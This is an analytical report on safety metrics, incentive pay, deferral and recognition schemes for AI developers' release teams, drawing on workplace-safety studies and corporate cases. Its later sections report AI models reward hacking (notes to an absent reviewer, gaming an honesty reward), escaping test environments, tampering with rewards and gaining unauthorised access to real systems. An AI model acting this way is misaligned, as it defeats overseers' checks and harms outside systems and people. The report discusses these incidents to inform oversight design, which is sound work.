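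A team can reduce the noise by counting something more common, such as near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. If one team has 40 a year and another has 80, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But staff decide whether to log a near miss, so a low count may mean that the team is safe or that its staff leave near misses unreported.

### Rewards for low injury counts

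There is limited direct evidence that workers hide injuries when a bonus depends on a low count, though the idea is plausible and many safety specialists believe it.

The main review is *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. OSHA is the federal regulator of workplace safety. GAO estimated that 22% of American manufacturers rewarded low rates of reported injury or illness, while 14% rewarded behaviour such as suggesting safety improvements. It found 26 sound studies of workplace safety. Six of these evaluated incentive programmes, and only two of the six looked at the programmes' effect on reporting. Neither found an effect. One of the two covered only rewards for behaviour, so the only direct evidence on rewards for low counts was a survey in which nurses in two states estimated how often people at their workplaces reported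 injuries.

The evidence of under-reporting came mostly from interviews. GAO spoke to more than 50 experts and officials, and several said that workers may conceal a minor injury to keep a large reward. They expected more concealment when the whole team loses its reward over one person's injury. GAO says better studies are lacking because researchers can't see workers' medical records and so can't identify those who hid an injury.

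GAO opens with BP's refinery at Texas City, where an explosion in March 2005 killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. Workers' bonuses there depended on low injury rates, and an independent panel later found that workers feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. The combination is troubling, but the case doesn't establish that the bonuses kept workers from reporting.

Later evidence is mixed. Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2013), in *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*, ran an anonymous survey of 1,020 apprentice carpenters in and around Chicago and St Louis, with a response rate of 85%. Almost a third said that workers on their current site rarely or never reported injuries. The survey compared how many apprentices said that workers reported injuries all or most of the time on sites with and without each policy:

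| Policy on the site | Ratio, compared with sites without it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline for injured workers | 0.51 | 0.34 to 0.78 |
| Reward for an individual without injuries | 1.23 | 1.04 to 1.46 |
| Reward for a group with few injuries | 1.26 | 1.03 to 1.53 |
| Reward for a supervisor with few reported injuries | 1.00 | 0.75 to 1.33 |

Discipline was associated with about half as much reporting. Rewards for workers were associated with slightly more, the opposite of what GAO's experts would have predicted. Companies with reward schemes may also take safety more seriously in other ways, which could explain this result. Lipscomb and colleagues warn that they measured association, not cause. The few apprentices who commented on incentives disagreed. One thought prizes were the only thing that worked, while another described crews who hid injuries to get a bonus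 after 100 days.

People also under-report for reasons unrelated to bonuses. Kyung, Lee and colleagues reviewed 20 American studies in *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (2023) and found that between 20% and 91% of workers with an injury or illness had not reported it to managers or claimed compensation. The range is wide partly because the studies counted different things, from needle injuries to back pain. Workers' reasons included fear, the effort involved, distrust of what would follow, and a belief that the injury was minor or just part of the job. An engineer with a vague worry about a model could keep quiet for any of these reasons.

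The most recent figures come from a survey of 72 companies that Oguz Erkal, Bowley and colleagues (2025) conducted for a construction-safety research alliance and reported in the *CSRA Annual Safety in Practice Report*. Twenty-four of the companies tied pay to safety measures, and 21 of those used TRIR. Respondents from that group described frontline workers who were afraid to report injuries and managers who downgraded injuries so that they wouldn't count. In a separate analysis, the recorded injury rate rose by about 30% on average at companies that had considered alternatives to TRIR. Recorded injuries also rose significantly at one company that stopped basing pay on TRIR. Oguz Erkal and colleagues suggest that more honest reporting could explain both rises, but a real decline in safety could also explain them.

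The evidence against punishing people for injuries is stronger than the evidence against rewarding them for low injury counts, but AI developers should still be wary of such rewards. An engineer who loses a large bonus by logging an incident may well see the loss as a punishment. Safety concerns are also easier to hide than injuries, since a broken wrist needs a doctor, while a tester's unease about a model leaves no trace unless someone writes it down. It is safer never to reward a low count of anything that staff have to log themselves.

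### Individuals, teams and executives

Process measures are nearly always better for assessing individuals. An engineer can finish the required tests, write up the results clearly and answer concerns on time. One person has little influence over the number of serious incidents in a year, and with rates this low the count would be mostly chance. Counting the concerns someone raises is also unwise, because it encourages people to raise trivial ones. A reviewer can instead read a few and judge their quality.

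A team can share responsibility for process measures that depend on several people, such as how quickly it fixes near misses. Team outcome measures add peer pressure, which can help or hurt. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, describes a Swedish scheme that gave each group of drivers 200 kronor per vehicle. Each accident cost the group 100 or 200 kronor, depending on how serious it was, and after a year the drivers spent what remained on a party or a trip. Pressure from colleagues may well make people drive more carefully, and a dented car is hard to conceal. In a release team, the same pressure could discourage a colleague from logging a concern.

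Executives control budgets and schedules, so their measures should include whether safety work got the resources and time the company promised. Jan Leike complained that his team at OpenAI was short of computing power, which a company can measure and an auditor can check. An executive could also be responsible for the number of serious incidents across the whole company, which is a less noisy measure than one team's count. With twenty teams, the company would expect two incidents a year at the lower rate and four at the higher, and its chance of a year with none would be about 14% at the lower rate and 2% at the higher.

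Pressure on executives can reach everyone below them. In the survey by Oguz Erkal and colleagues, safety pay was concentrated among managers, and respondents described leaders whose overreactions to minor injuries made workers afraid to report them. An executive's outcome measure should therefore include only incidents that are hard to hide, such as those that outsiders have already noticed or that the company must report to California. Someone who doesn't report to that executive should decide which incidents count as serious.

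### Six measures for a model-release team

For a team of about 30 people who test a model, prepare it for release and present the results to the decision owner, the following metrics would cover most of the safety work without rewarding people for staying silent.

| Measure and definition | Data source | Likely gaming | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests finished: the share of required safety tests that the team completes on the final version before the release decision | Dated logs from the test system | Shortening the list, running shallow tests, or testing an earlier version | Someone outside the team controls the list and reruns a random sample |
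| Concerns answered: the share of logged safety concerns that get a written answer within five working days and before the decision | The log of concerns | Discouraging people from logging, or giving stock answers | The person who raised the concern can mark it unresolved, and an outside reviewer reads a sample |
| Planted faults found: the share of deliberately inserted faults that the team's testing catches | Exercises run by a separate red team | Leaking the faults, or tuning tests to familiar ones | The red team changes the faults each time and tells very few people |
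| Near misses fixed: the share of near misses with a proven fix within 30 days | The incident log and repeat tests | Logging only easy cases, or closing them early | Someone else repeats the test before closure, and an auditor looks into unusually low counts |
| Override conditions met: the share of conditions in override records that the team meets by the due date | Override records and deployment logs | Writing easy conditions, or proceeding without a record | An executive outside product development approves the conditions, and an auditor looks for missing records |
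| Serious incidents: the number in the first 90 days after release that meet a written definition | Incident log, user complaints and outside reports | Leaving incidents out, or calling them minor | People outside the team classify incidents, and the count has no effect on the team's reviews |

Suppose the list for one release has 60 tests and the team finishes 54, or 90%. If the team could delete the other six from the list, it would score 100% without any more testing. The share of concerns answered on time can be inflated in the same way. A team that answers nine of twelve concerns on time scores 75%, but it would score 100% if colleagues had talked the other three people out of logging theirs. The company therefore needs a separate estimate of how many concerns are never logged.

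Low counts deserve as much attention as high ones. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, a survey at a Korean semiconductor company, found that many more people had symptoms than the 445 whose pain the company clinic was managing. It recommends investigating departments with too few cases as well as those with too many. AI developers should likewise investigate a release team that logs no near misses in a busy quarter.

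Planted faults are the most expensive of the six measures. If the team finds seven out of ten, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 90%, so the company should combine results from several releases before drawing conclusions. But no other measure tests, before release, whether the team can find a problem it isn't already checking for. If OpenAI had included a deliberately flattering model in its tests in early 2025, it might have noticed before the GPT-4o update reached users that it had no test for sycophancy.

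## Tying safety measures to reviews, promotion and pay

Companies usually tie safety measures to pay by adding a safety score to the annual bonus. At an AI developer, this will rarely be enough to make someone delay a launch, because the bonus is small compared with the shares that staff own. The company can put more at stake by making safety a condition for a bonus, a share award or a team's return to its normal work, but this also gives people a stronger reason to cheat.

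### Who the scheme covers

The scheme should start with the people who can move a launch date: the decision owner, the executives who set the schedule and the managers who run the release team. Testers should be left out of it and paid a plain salary.

A company can also cover all employees, as Microsoft and Boeing have done. This makes it harder for anyone to treat safety as another department's job. But an accountant may have little to write in the safety section of a review, and employees who fill it in without thinking soon learn that nobody reads their answers.

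For many engineers, promotion matters more than the bonus. Suppose a promotion adds $50,000 a year and the engineer stays for four more years, for a total of $200,000. If safety counts for 30% of a $60,000 annual bonus, only $18,000 a year depends on it, or $72,000 over the same four years. The company could therefore ask every candidate for promotion to describe a safety concern they handled, and count a justified delay as completed work. The promotion committee should judge the delay on what people knew at the time, since it may have been sensible to look for faults even if none were found.

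### An added score or a condition

Boeing gave safety an unusually large weight in annual bonuses after a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight in January 2024. Financial results had determined 75% of the bonus, and operational goals, which included safety and quality, the other 25%. Under a new plan announced that March, safety and quality determined 60% of the bonus in the commercial aircraft division. Boeing also required employees to complete training in product safety and quality before they could receive any bonus.

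Boeing's plan therefore combined two rules. It used an additive rule for results, under which safety is one score among several and a good result elsewhere can make up for a bad safety score. It used a condition rule only for training, which is easy to complete and check. Under a condition rule, nobody who misses the safety requirement gets a bonus, however good their other results.

The two rules can reward opposite decisions. For example, suppose a release manager has a target bonus of $60,000 and 60 required safety tests, and the safety score is the share of tests finished. The manager can launch on time with 30 tests finished, for a business score of 120%, or finish all 60 and launch late, for a business score of 80%.

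With a 30% weight for safety, launching on time pays 0.7 × 120% + 0.3 × 50% = 99% of the target, or $59,400. Launching late pays 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 100% = 86%, or $51,600. The manager earns $7,800 more by skipping half the tests. Launching late pays more only if the safety weight exceeds about 44%.

Under the condition rule, the business score sets the whole bonus, but the manager gets nothing if they finish less than 90% of the tests. The manager then earns nothing for launching on time and $48,000 for launching late. A third option is to multiply the two scores.

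| Rule | On time, 30 tests finished | Late, 60 tests finished | Value of one more test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, 30% for safety | $59,400 | $51,600 | $300 |
| Additive, 60% for safety | $46,800 | $55,200 | $600 |
| Condition of 90% | $0 | $48,000 | Up to $72,000 for the 54th test, nothing for any other |
| Business score × safety score | $36,000 | $48,000 | $800 to $1,200 |

The last column shows the problem with the condition rule. A manager who has finished 53 tests and wants to launch on time stands to gain $72,000 from one more, and may be tempted to run a shallow test or have an awkward one removed from the list. Whoever checks the results will also know that a single failed test could cost a colleague the entire bonus. After the 54th test, the manager has no financial reason to keep testing.

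A condition therefore works best for something people can fully control and that leaves little room for argument. One example is requiring every logged concern to have a written answer or an override record before the decision. Someone who proceeds despite a concern for a good reason can still meet that condition by writing the reason down. For graded measures, such as the share of tests finished, multiplying the scores seems better because a poor safety score then reduces the whole bonus without a sudden drop at any point.

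Transocean's bonuses for 2010 show how badly an additive rule can go wrong. That April, an explosion on the company's Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, nine of them Transocean employees. Safety counted for a quarter of executives' cash bonuses. Transocean measured it with TRIR, the usual American injury rate, and a second rate that gave more weight to potentially severe events. The company told shareholders in its 2011 proxy statement that 2010 was "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". Executives received about two-thirds of the possible safety bonus. After a public outcry, senior executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

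TRIR counts a death as one case, the same as a cut that needs stitches, so a drop in minor injuries can offset the deaths in a disaster. A condition that cancelled the safety bonus after any death would have prevented the payment. Transocean had withheld executives' safety bonuses a year earlier, after four workers died, but it did so at its own discretion and was not obliged to do it again.

### Who gives the rating

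A line manager usually knows an employee's work best, but often wants the product to launch and may have a bonus that depends on it. The manager can supply the facts while someone outside product development gives the safety rating. Two people could also rate the same sample of cases separately. If they often disagree, the measure is too vague for anyone's pay to depend on it.

Independent raters still need enough time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar problem with reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't suggest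 that the reviewers had anything to gain. People who rate their colleagues' safety work as a launch approaches will have the same backlog, and they will also know that a low score costs someone money.

### Holding pay back and reclaiming it

Harm from a model may appear long after the company has paid the bonus for releasing it. Banks faced a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when traders collected bonuses on loans and investments that later failed. Regulators responded with deferral, which delays part of a bonus for several years so the bank can cancel it if problems emerge. They also introduced clawback, which lets the bank reclaim money it has already paid.

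British regulators went furthest. From 2016 they made the most senior bankers wait up to seven years for the deferred part of a bonus, and banks could claw money back for at least seven years. In 2025 the regulators roughly halved the wait, partly to help London compete for staff. AI developers also compete hard for a small number of people, so a developer that defers pay when its rivals don't may struggle to keep the policy.

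Some evidence suggests that deferred pay makes bankers more careful. *Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance during the Crisis* (Bennett, Güntay and Unal, 2015) examined pensions and deferred pay, which executives may lose if their bank fails. Banks whose chief executives held more pensions and deferred pay relative to shares in 2006 had a lower risk of default and performed better in the financial crisis. But banks that were already cautious may have chosen to pay this way, so the pay may not have caused these results.

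*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) models a bank that must defer its managers' pay but can redesign the rest of their contracts. Moderate deferral can lead managers to take more care over risk, depending on how good their other job offers are and how quickly information about their decisions arrives. Very strict deferral always leads them to take less care in the model, because the bank adjusts the contract in ways that weaken their incentive to manage risk.

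Clawback can also shift bad behaviour to areas the rule doesn't cover. American companies that adopted it voluntarily, mostly to deter false accounts, later had fewer accounting restatements. But Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015) found in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management* that managers at these companies manipulated the accounts less and instead raised short-term profits by other means, such as cutting research spending. Similarly, managers at an AI developer that reclaimed bonuses only after cyberattacks might neglect other dangers.

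Boards sometimes use these powers. After Wells Fargo staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission to meet sales targets, the bank's board cancelled or reclaimed well over $100 million in pay from two senior executives. It did so in 2016 and 2017, after the scandal had become public and leaving their pay alone would have been hard to defend.

Deferring part of a bonus is a weaker deterrent when harm is unlikely. Suppose the release manager's hurried launch has a 5% chance of causing serious harm within three years, and the company would cancel the deferred half of the $60,000 bonus if it did. The manager's expected loss is 5% of $30,000, or $1,500, far less than the $7,800 gained by hurrying. Even if the company would cancel the whole bonus, the expected loss would be only $3,000.

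The threat is stronger if it depends on conduct that the company can usually detect, such as hiding a test result, pressing a colleague to withdraw a concern or launching without an override record. An auditor might find most such cases, even if no one was harmed. Basing the penalty on conduct would also protect a decision owner who recorded a risk honestly and turned out to be wrong. If that person lost money, the next decision owner would write a less honest record. For staff in California, deferring pay is also more practical than clawing it back, because state law restricts employers from taking back wages they have already paid.

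### Microsoft's security priority

In 2024, Microsoft tied executive pay and every employee's review to cybersecurity. Like AI safety, security competes with launches and tends to get attention after something has gone wrong.

In 2023 Chinese hackers got into the Microsoft email accounts of more than 500 people, including senior American officials. In April 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, an American government panel, called the company's security culture "inadequate" and said Microsoft should hold all senior leaders accountable for repairing it. According to GeekWire, a technology news site, Microsoft said in May that part of senior executives' pay would depend on progress in security. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to put security ahead of any competing priority, including new features.

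On 5 August 2024 Microsoft extended the policy to all employees' reviews. Each employee had to set a "Security Core Priority" and discuss progress on it with their manager, usually two or three times a year. One part was the same for everyone, and an optional part could reflect the person's job. The priority was "a key input for managers" in recommending rewards, according to a staff FAQ quoted by HR Grapevine (2024). Staff who neglected it could miss promotions, pay rises and bonuses. Microsoft didn't specify how much the priority would count, so a manager could treat it as decisive or almost ignore it.

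Reports from late 2025 seem to disagree about whether Microsoft kept security as a required priority in employee reviews. The Verge reported in December that Microsoft had removed its company-wide security and diversity priorities from reviews in November, along with the question about how an employee had made the company more secure. People Matters' *Microsoft updates policy, removes DEI from required employee assessment areas*, which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*, says that security remained the only required priority. Business Chief's *Why is Microsoft Rolling Back its DEI Commitments?* agrees.

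Microsoft's internal announcement renamed core priorities as goals and called for "at least one goal focused on security", according to a Verge article reproduced in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft is quietly walking back its diversity efforts*. Every employee still had to set a security goal, but the requirement was weaker because Microsoft had removed the separate question on security.

Security also shares its place with more priorities than it did in 2024, when the August memo put it "above all else". Microsoft's *Recommitting to our why, what, and how* (2025) lists three business priorities: security, quality and AI transformation. AI transformation is a likely source of deployment pressure. Nadella's *Updates in two of our core priorities*, an undated message to staff about a new head of security, still counts security and quality among the company's core priorities. But in November 2026 the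 Azure cloud division announced larger share awards for its best performers and tougher conversations with those who fell short, and its head cited intense competition in AI, according to Business Today's *'Bigger rewards, tougher reviews'*. If Azure's managers judge performance mainly by what people ship, the new awards will make the security goal count for relatively less.

### What Microsoft's progress reports show

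According to Microsoft's *September 2024 progress report*, the company had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security, removed 730,000 unused applications and closed 5.75 million inactive tenants (the separate areas where its cloud customers and staff keep their accounts and data). Senior leaders reviewed progress every week. Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus* reports that by April 2025, 99% of employees had completed the basic security courses and all 14 deputy security chiefs had listed and ranked their risks.

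These are mostly process measures, and some are impressive. Closing 5.75 million tenants, for example, gives attackers fewer ways in. But the reports don't show that the link to reviews or pay caused any of this work, or that the work led to fewer break-ins. The September report came out only weeks after the review policy began. The April report came out before the end of the first fiscal year under that policy, so Microsoft had not yet settled a full year's rewards. Much of the work would probably have happened without the policy, given 34,000 engineers and weekly attention from senior leaders.

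Microsoft could have learned more about the policy's effect from its staggered rollout. In August 2024 the new priority was available to most employees, and the company was still extending it to others around the world. Microsoft could have compared how quickly similar teams with and without the priority fixed known weaknesses. That would have been a fair test if the delays were unrelated to how secure each team already was.

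The September report acknowledges that developers tend to work around a security rule that makes them less productive. The Verge's article gives a possible example of deployment pressure overcoming the policy. When Microsoft added a model from Elon Musk's company xAI to its coding assistant in 2025, an anonymous employee said it went out "with a rushed security review, a coerced and unwilling engineering team". This is one person's account, but the launch happened while security was supposed to be part of everyone's performance review.

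### Safety goals in executive pay

Profit and share price leave out much of the harm a company does to other people, and they may reflect a danger only after it has become a disaster. An explicit safety goal gives executives a reason to act earlier and shows everyone below them what the board cares about. *Corporate Governance and the Rise of Integrating Corporate Social Responsibility Criteria in Executive Compensation* (Flammer, Hong and Minor, 2019), a study of large American companies, offers some support for this. After companies tied executive pay to social and environmental goals, their emissions fell, they developed more green technology, and their market value rose. The study tries to separate the effect of pay from other changes, but a board that adopts such goals may well also be changing the company in other ways.

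In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) examine the pay plans of America's 100 largest listed companies and argue against tying executives' pay to environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals. They argue that these goals usually cover a few aspects of the welfare of a few groups, so executives may neglect everything else. They also found that outsiders could hardly ever tell whether the goals were demanding or just a way to pay executives more. In *ESG Overperformance?*, Badawi and Bartlett (2024) found that executives missed their ESG goals much less often than their financial ones.

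Microsoft's figures are consistent with that worry. According to its *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), 70% of Nadella's cash bonus depended on financial results and 30% on the board's assessment of his operational performance. The operational part included a new category for security, alongside culture and a category for products and customers. The possible indicators for security ranged from reducing cybersecurity risk, which an auditor could check in part, to "security mindset culture", which would be much harder to verify. The board paid the financial part at 117% of target and the operational part at about 152%. Nadella may have earned both, but a board has far more discretion in rating culture than in calculating revenue.

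The critique applies most to vague goals that a board sets and grades for its own chief executive, and less to a condition that a release manager must meet and an independent auditor can check. An AI developer could address much of the critique by publishing the measure, the target and the result. Narrow goals would still be a problem. Microsoft's security category, for example, would do little to stop the release of a sycophantic model.

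### When shares outweigh the bonus

Microsoft pays its executives mostly in shares. For fiscal 2025, Nadella's target share award was $50 million, or 83% of his target pay, so the total was about $60 million. His salary was $2.5 million, according to Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*, which leaves a target cash bonus of about $7.5 million. The operational part of the bonus was 30%, or about $2.25 million. If its three categories counted equally, security was worth about $750,000 at target, or 1.25% of his total target pay.

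The share award was based mainly on revenue growth, with an adjustment for how the shares performed against the market. A change of 1.5 percentage points in the award's payout was worth as much as the whole security category under the equal split. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, reports that Nadella's pay fell to $90.6 million in fiscal 2026 because of weaker Xbox revenue.

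Shares may make up an even larger part of pay at AI developers. The *Wall Street Journal* reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. A few very large awards probably raised this average above what many employees received.

Suppose the release manager with an $18,000 safety bonus also owns $2 million of the company's shares. If an early launch raises the company's value by 0.9%, the gain on the shares would offset the loss of the entire bonus. For someone with $20 million in shares, a rise of 0.09% is enough. Few single launches change a company's value much, but one that secures a funding round might.

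Shares can also encourage caution. If the same launch has a 5% chance of a disaster that would take 20% off the company's value, the manager with $2 million in shares faces an expected loss of $20,000, slightly more than the $18,000 gain from a 0.9% rise. But this only works if the manager takes the danger seriously, can't sell first and expects the harm to lower the share price. Harm that falls mainly on people outside the company may never lower it.

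A developer that wants safety to affect its staff's finances should therefore attach the condition to new share awards. Holding back 10% of a $1.5 million award puts $150,000 at risk, more than eight times the safety bonus in the example. This would have little effect on founders and early employees, who may already own shares worth hundreds of millions of dollars. For them, it is better to give someone with no financial interest a say in the decision, as Anthropic does with its Long-Term Benefit Trust in certain cases.

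### Controlling a team's time

A company can also change what people are allowed to work on. In early April 2026 Anthropic decided that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, so it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Anthropic set strict criteria for each team to meet before returning to its previous work, and most had met them by early summer.

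This applies a condition rule to a team's time instead of its pay. It takes effect at once, and even someone with a fortune in shares can't ship a feature while the team is assigned to security. It also removes some of the conflict between tasks, because an engineer told to stop building features loses nothing by spending the whole week on security. Nobody has to decide whose fault the problem was. Anthropic presents the move as a response to growing danger and doesn't describe it as a punishment.

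Exit criteria have some of the same weaknesses as a bonus condition. A team that wants its old work back has a reason to meet them with as little effort as possible, so someone outside the team should confirm that it has. Anthropic's account does not describe the criteria or identify who judged whether they were met. If the company moved people only after they reported problems, they would learn to report fewer. The company would do better to base the decision on evidence that doesn't depend on the team's own reports, such as an external attack test.

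The spring work also overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, as Anthropic acknowledges. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests in an outside company's environment. The teams could have met every criterion and still overlooked evaluations.

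## Recognising people who prevent a safety problem

A company can give engineers time for preventive work, as Anthropic did in April 2026, and still promote the people who handle emergencies. Repenning and Sterman's *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001) examines why companies neglect prevention even when it pays for itself. The title comes from a remark by an engineer at a car company.

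### How firefighting crowds out prevention

In Repenning and Sterman's model, the output of a process depends on how long people work and how much usable work each hour yields, which they call capability. A manager who needs more output can demand longer hours or improve capability through maintenance, training and better tools. Improving capability usually has a more lasting effect, but it takes months for a simple machine and can take years for product development. When people under pressure skip this work, output rises at once because they have more time to produce and capability decays slowly. Once capability does decay, breakdowns multiply, the company falls further behind and managers add more pressure, a cycle Repenning and Sterman call the capability trap.

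Managers in the trap tend to think pressure works better than it does. Suppose a manager demands six more productive hours a week from each person, and people find two by taking fewer breaks and four by cutting training and maintenance. The manager sees six extra hours, concludes that the staff had been slacking, and overestimates the benefit of pressure by a factor of three.

Promotion makes the trap harder to leave, because companies that depend on last-minute rescues promote the rescuers, who tend to favour people like themselves. Engineers at every company in the research hid serious design problems because they feared their managers. At one company, they called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club", where each of them overstated their own progress and hoped that someone else's fault would come to light first.

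This account rests on more than a dozen case studies and a set of simulations. The best figures come from the chemical company Du Pont, which began moving some plants from emergency repairs to planned maintenance in the early 1990s. At those plants, the average time between pump failures rose by 12% with each doubling of operating experience, and maintenance costs fell by 20%. At 23 comparable plants outside the programme, that time rose by 5% and costs rose by 7%. The plants that took part may have had better managers to begin with, and none of this evidence tests whether recognition helps.

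BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, shows why prevention programmes need protection early on. Its maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months of a similar programme. The time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58, but a manager whose bonus depended on the first six months would have cancelled the programme.

AI developers also bear the burden of prevention before they see the benefit. In April 2026 Anthropic froze all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for about a month. Staff rebuilt the system for checking the environments and flagged more than 10% of them for faults, including broken tasks and tasks that let the model cheat. The disruption was obvious immediately, but the benefit is much harder to see than at a refinery, where pump failures are common enough to count.

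OpenAI may have missed a chance to prevent the Hugging Face break-in that summer. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, in the weeks before the break-in, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped their testing environment. No court has tested the claim. If it is true, an engineer who had acted on those signs might have prevented the break-in, and colleagues would have seen only an interrupted experiment.

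### Showing that a prevented issue was real

A recognition scheme needs a definition of a prevented issue that a sceptical product manager would accept. A finding can count if there was a real fault in a model, a training environment or a safeguard, the fault would probably have got past the next planned step, and someone fixed it before it caused harm. Someone who raises a concern that doesn't meet this definition may still deserve credit for good judgement.

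Someone other than the finder should reproduce the fault on the same version of the model and record how often it appears. This also protects against the familiar trick of creating a problem in order to discover it. The change history usually shows who introduced a fault. A company should thank people who admit their mistakes, but not give them a prize that a more careful colleague had no chance to win.

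The next step is to estimate severity. Suppose a fault appears in 0.05% of conversations and the product has a million conversations a day. That makes 500 bad conversations a day, or 5,000 if ordinary monitoring would have taken ten days to detect the fault. If a later test would have caught it 60% of the time anyway, the early discovery prevented about 2,000 bad conversations on average. The people who classify real incidents should rate the result on the same scale, so that the company can compare the harm it prevented with the harm it failed to prevent.

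A developer can recognise someone for preventing a safety problem only if there is a record of what would have shipped. The team should save the faulty version, its settings, the planned release date and the list of remaining checks. It is best to do this on the day someone finds the fault, because engineers overwrite old versions and a fault that looked alarming at first can seem trivial three months later.

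### Nominations and anonymity

Anyone should be able to nominate anyone, including themselves. Open nominations favour confident people with friendly managers, so a reviewer should also go through the log of closed concerns and near misses every month and nominate anyone who was overlooked. A panel outside the release team can then choose whom to recognise. It would help to include one engineer from a team that has lost time to a delay, since colleagues will take the recognition more seriously if someone affected by a delay supports it.

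Someone who finds a safety problem should be able to stay out of the announcement. Publicity reveals who held up a launch, and some people would prefer a quiet note in their promotion file. The panel can still add that note after a confidential report, because it knows the finder's name. It can't do so after a fully anonymous report, but the reporting system can issue a code that lets the finder claim the credit later. In a team of six, the technical details may identify the finder even without a name, so the company may need to delay the announcement by a few months or describe several cases together.

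### Crediting a delay that proves unnecessary

Most delays for safety will reveal no fault. If the company credits people only for delays that reveal one, it teaches them to stay silent unless they are already sure.

A fairer test compares the cost of the delay with the harm the person had reason to expect. If a two-day delay costs $500,000 and the suspected fault would cause $20 million of damage, the delay is worthwhile whenever the chance that the fault is real is above 2.5%. At 10%, the expected saving is $2 million, four times the cost. No fault will be found in nine out of ten such delays, but the people who called for them deserve as much credit for their judgement as the person whose delay uncovers a real one.

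The person raising a concern should write down the estimated probability that it is real before anyone knows the answer, because hindsight changes how likely a fault seems to have been. People who want credit have a reason to exaggerate, but the company can check the staff's estimates as a group over time. If staff rate 40 concerns at about 10% and only one turns out to be real, their estimates are probably too high. An individual will rarely raise enough concerns for a fair comparison.

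### Anthropic's three lost days

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview after staff saw signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to earn reward during training without doing the task. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. It had apparently learned to do this in environments whose instructions did mention one. It also gamed a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding many disclaimers and caveats.

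Anthropic went back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from before the behaviour appeared. Staff changed the environments so that the model wouldn't learn the same habits again, and then resumed training. The company's account doesn't name whoever noticed the notes or describe any recognition. If a colleague had nominated that person, the panel's file might have looked like this:

| Entry | What Anthropic has published | What the panel would still need |
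|---|---|---|
| Fault | Notes to an absent reviewer, and disclaimers that gamed an honesty reward | How often each appeared |
| Reproduction | Nothing specific | A comparison of the old and new checkpoints on the same tasks |
| Severity | A later experiment on a model that staff trained to cheat | An estimate for the three days alone |
| What would have shipped | Nothing specific | The saved version and the remaining checks |
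| Cost | Three days of training and the work on the environments | The cost in computing power and staff time |

The later experiment gives evidence of how severe the misbehaviour can be. Researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or staff had found hackable. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. Neither Anthropic's public models nor the same model before this training misbehaved to the same degree.

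That is closer to a worst case than to an estimate of what the rollback prevented. The researchers deliberately concentrated bad environments, while Mythos Preview spent three days in a normal mixture of environments and showed milder symptoms. Later checks might also have caught the problem, though perhaps not soon. With an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic didn't detect a tendency to hack rewards until late in training. A cautious panel would record a confirmed fault of moderate severity, with a small chance that it would have become much worse.

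The panel would also have to decide how to share the credit. Someone noticed the notes, other people had spent a year building tools that reveal this kind of behaviour, and a decision owner agreed to lose three days. Decision owners who accept such a delay are easy to forget, but they should be credited in the same announcement, because others who later face the same choice will have seen how they were treated.

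Anthropic suspects that its wider work on environments may have prevented worse incidents, but acknowledges that flaws in that work may have contributed to the incidents it disclosed in July. Catching the problem in February can deserve recognition even though other problems were not caught.

### Hospitals and Google

Hospitals have the longest experience with this kind of recognition. They call it a "good catch" when someone intercepts an error before it reaches a patient, such as when a nurse notices that the pharmacy has sent the wrong dose. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston tried a good-catch programme among its nurses in the mid-2000s. It replaced the term "near miss" with the more flattering "good catch", introduced an end-of-shift safety report and offered rewards backed by senior leaders. Reports of potential errors rose more than tenfold within months.

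Most of the increase in reports must have come from events that nurses had previously kept to themselves, since they probably didn't begin to encounter ten times as many errors. The hospital also changed several things at once, and a form that everyone fills in at the end of a shift could have produced much of the increase without any rewards.

Whether reporting reduces harm to patients depends on what the hospital does with the reports. Johns Hopkins tied its good-catch awards to hazards that a team then worked to remove, and most of the fixes behind its first 29 awards lasted. A lasting fix is closer to preventing harm than a report is, though it doesn't measure how many patients were injured. AI developers could likewise announce the credit only after someone has confirmed the fix.

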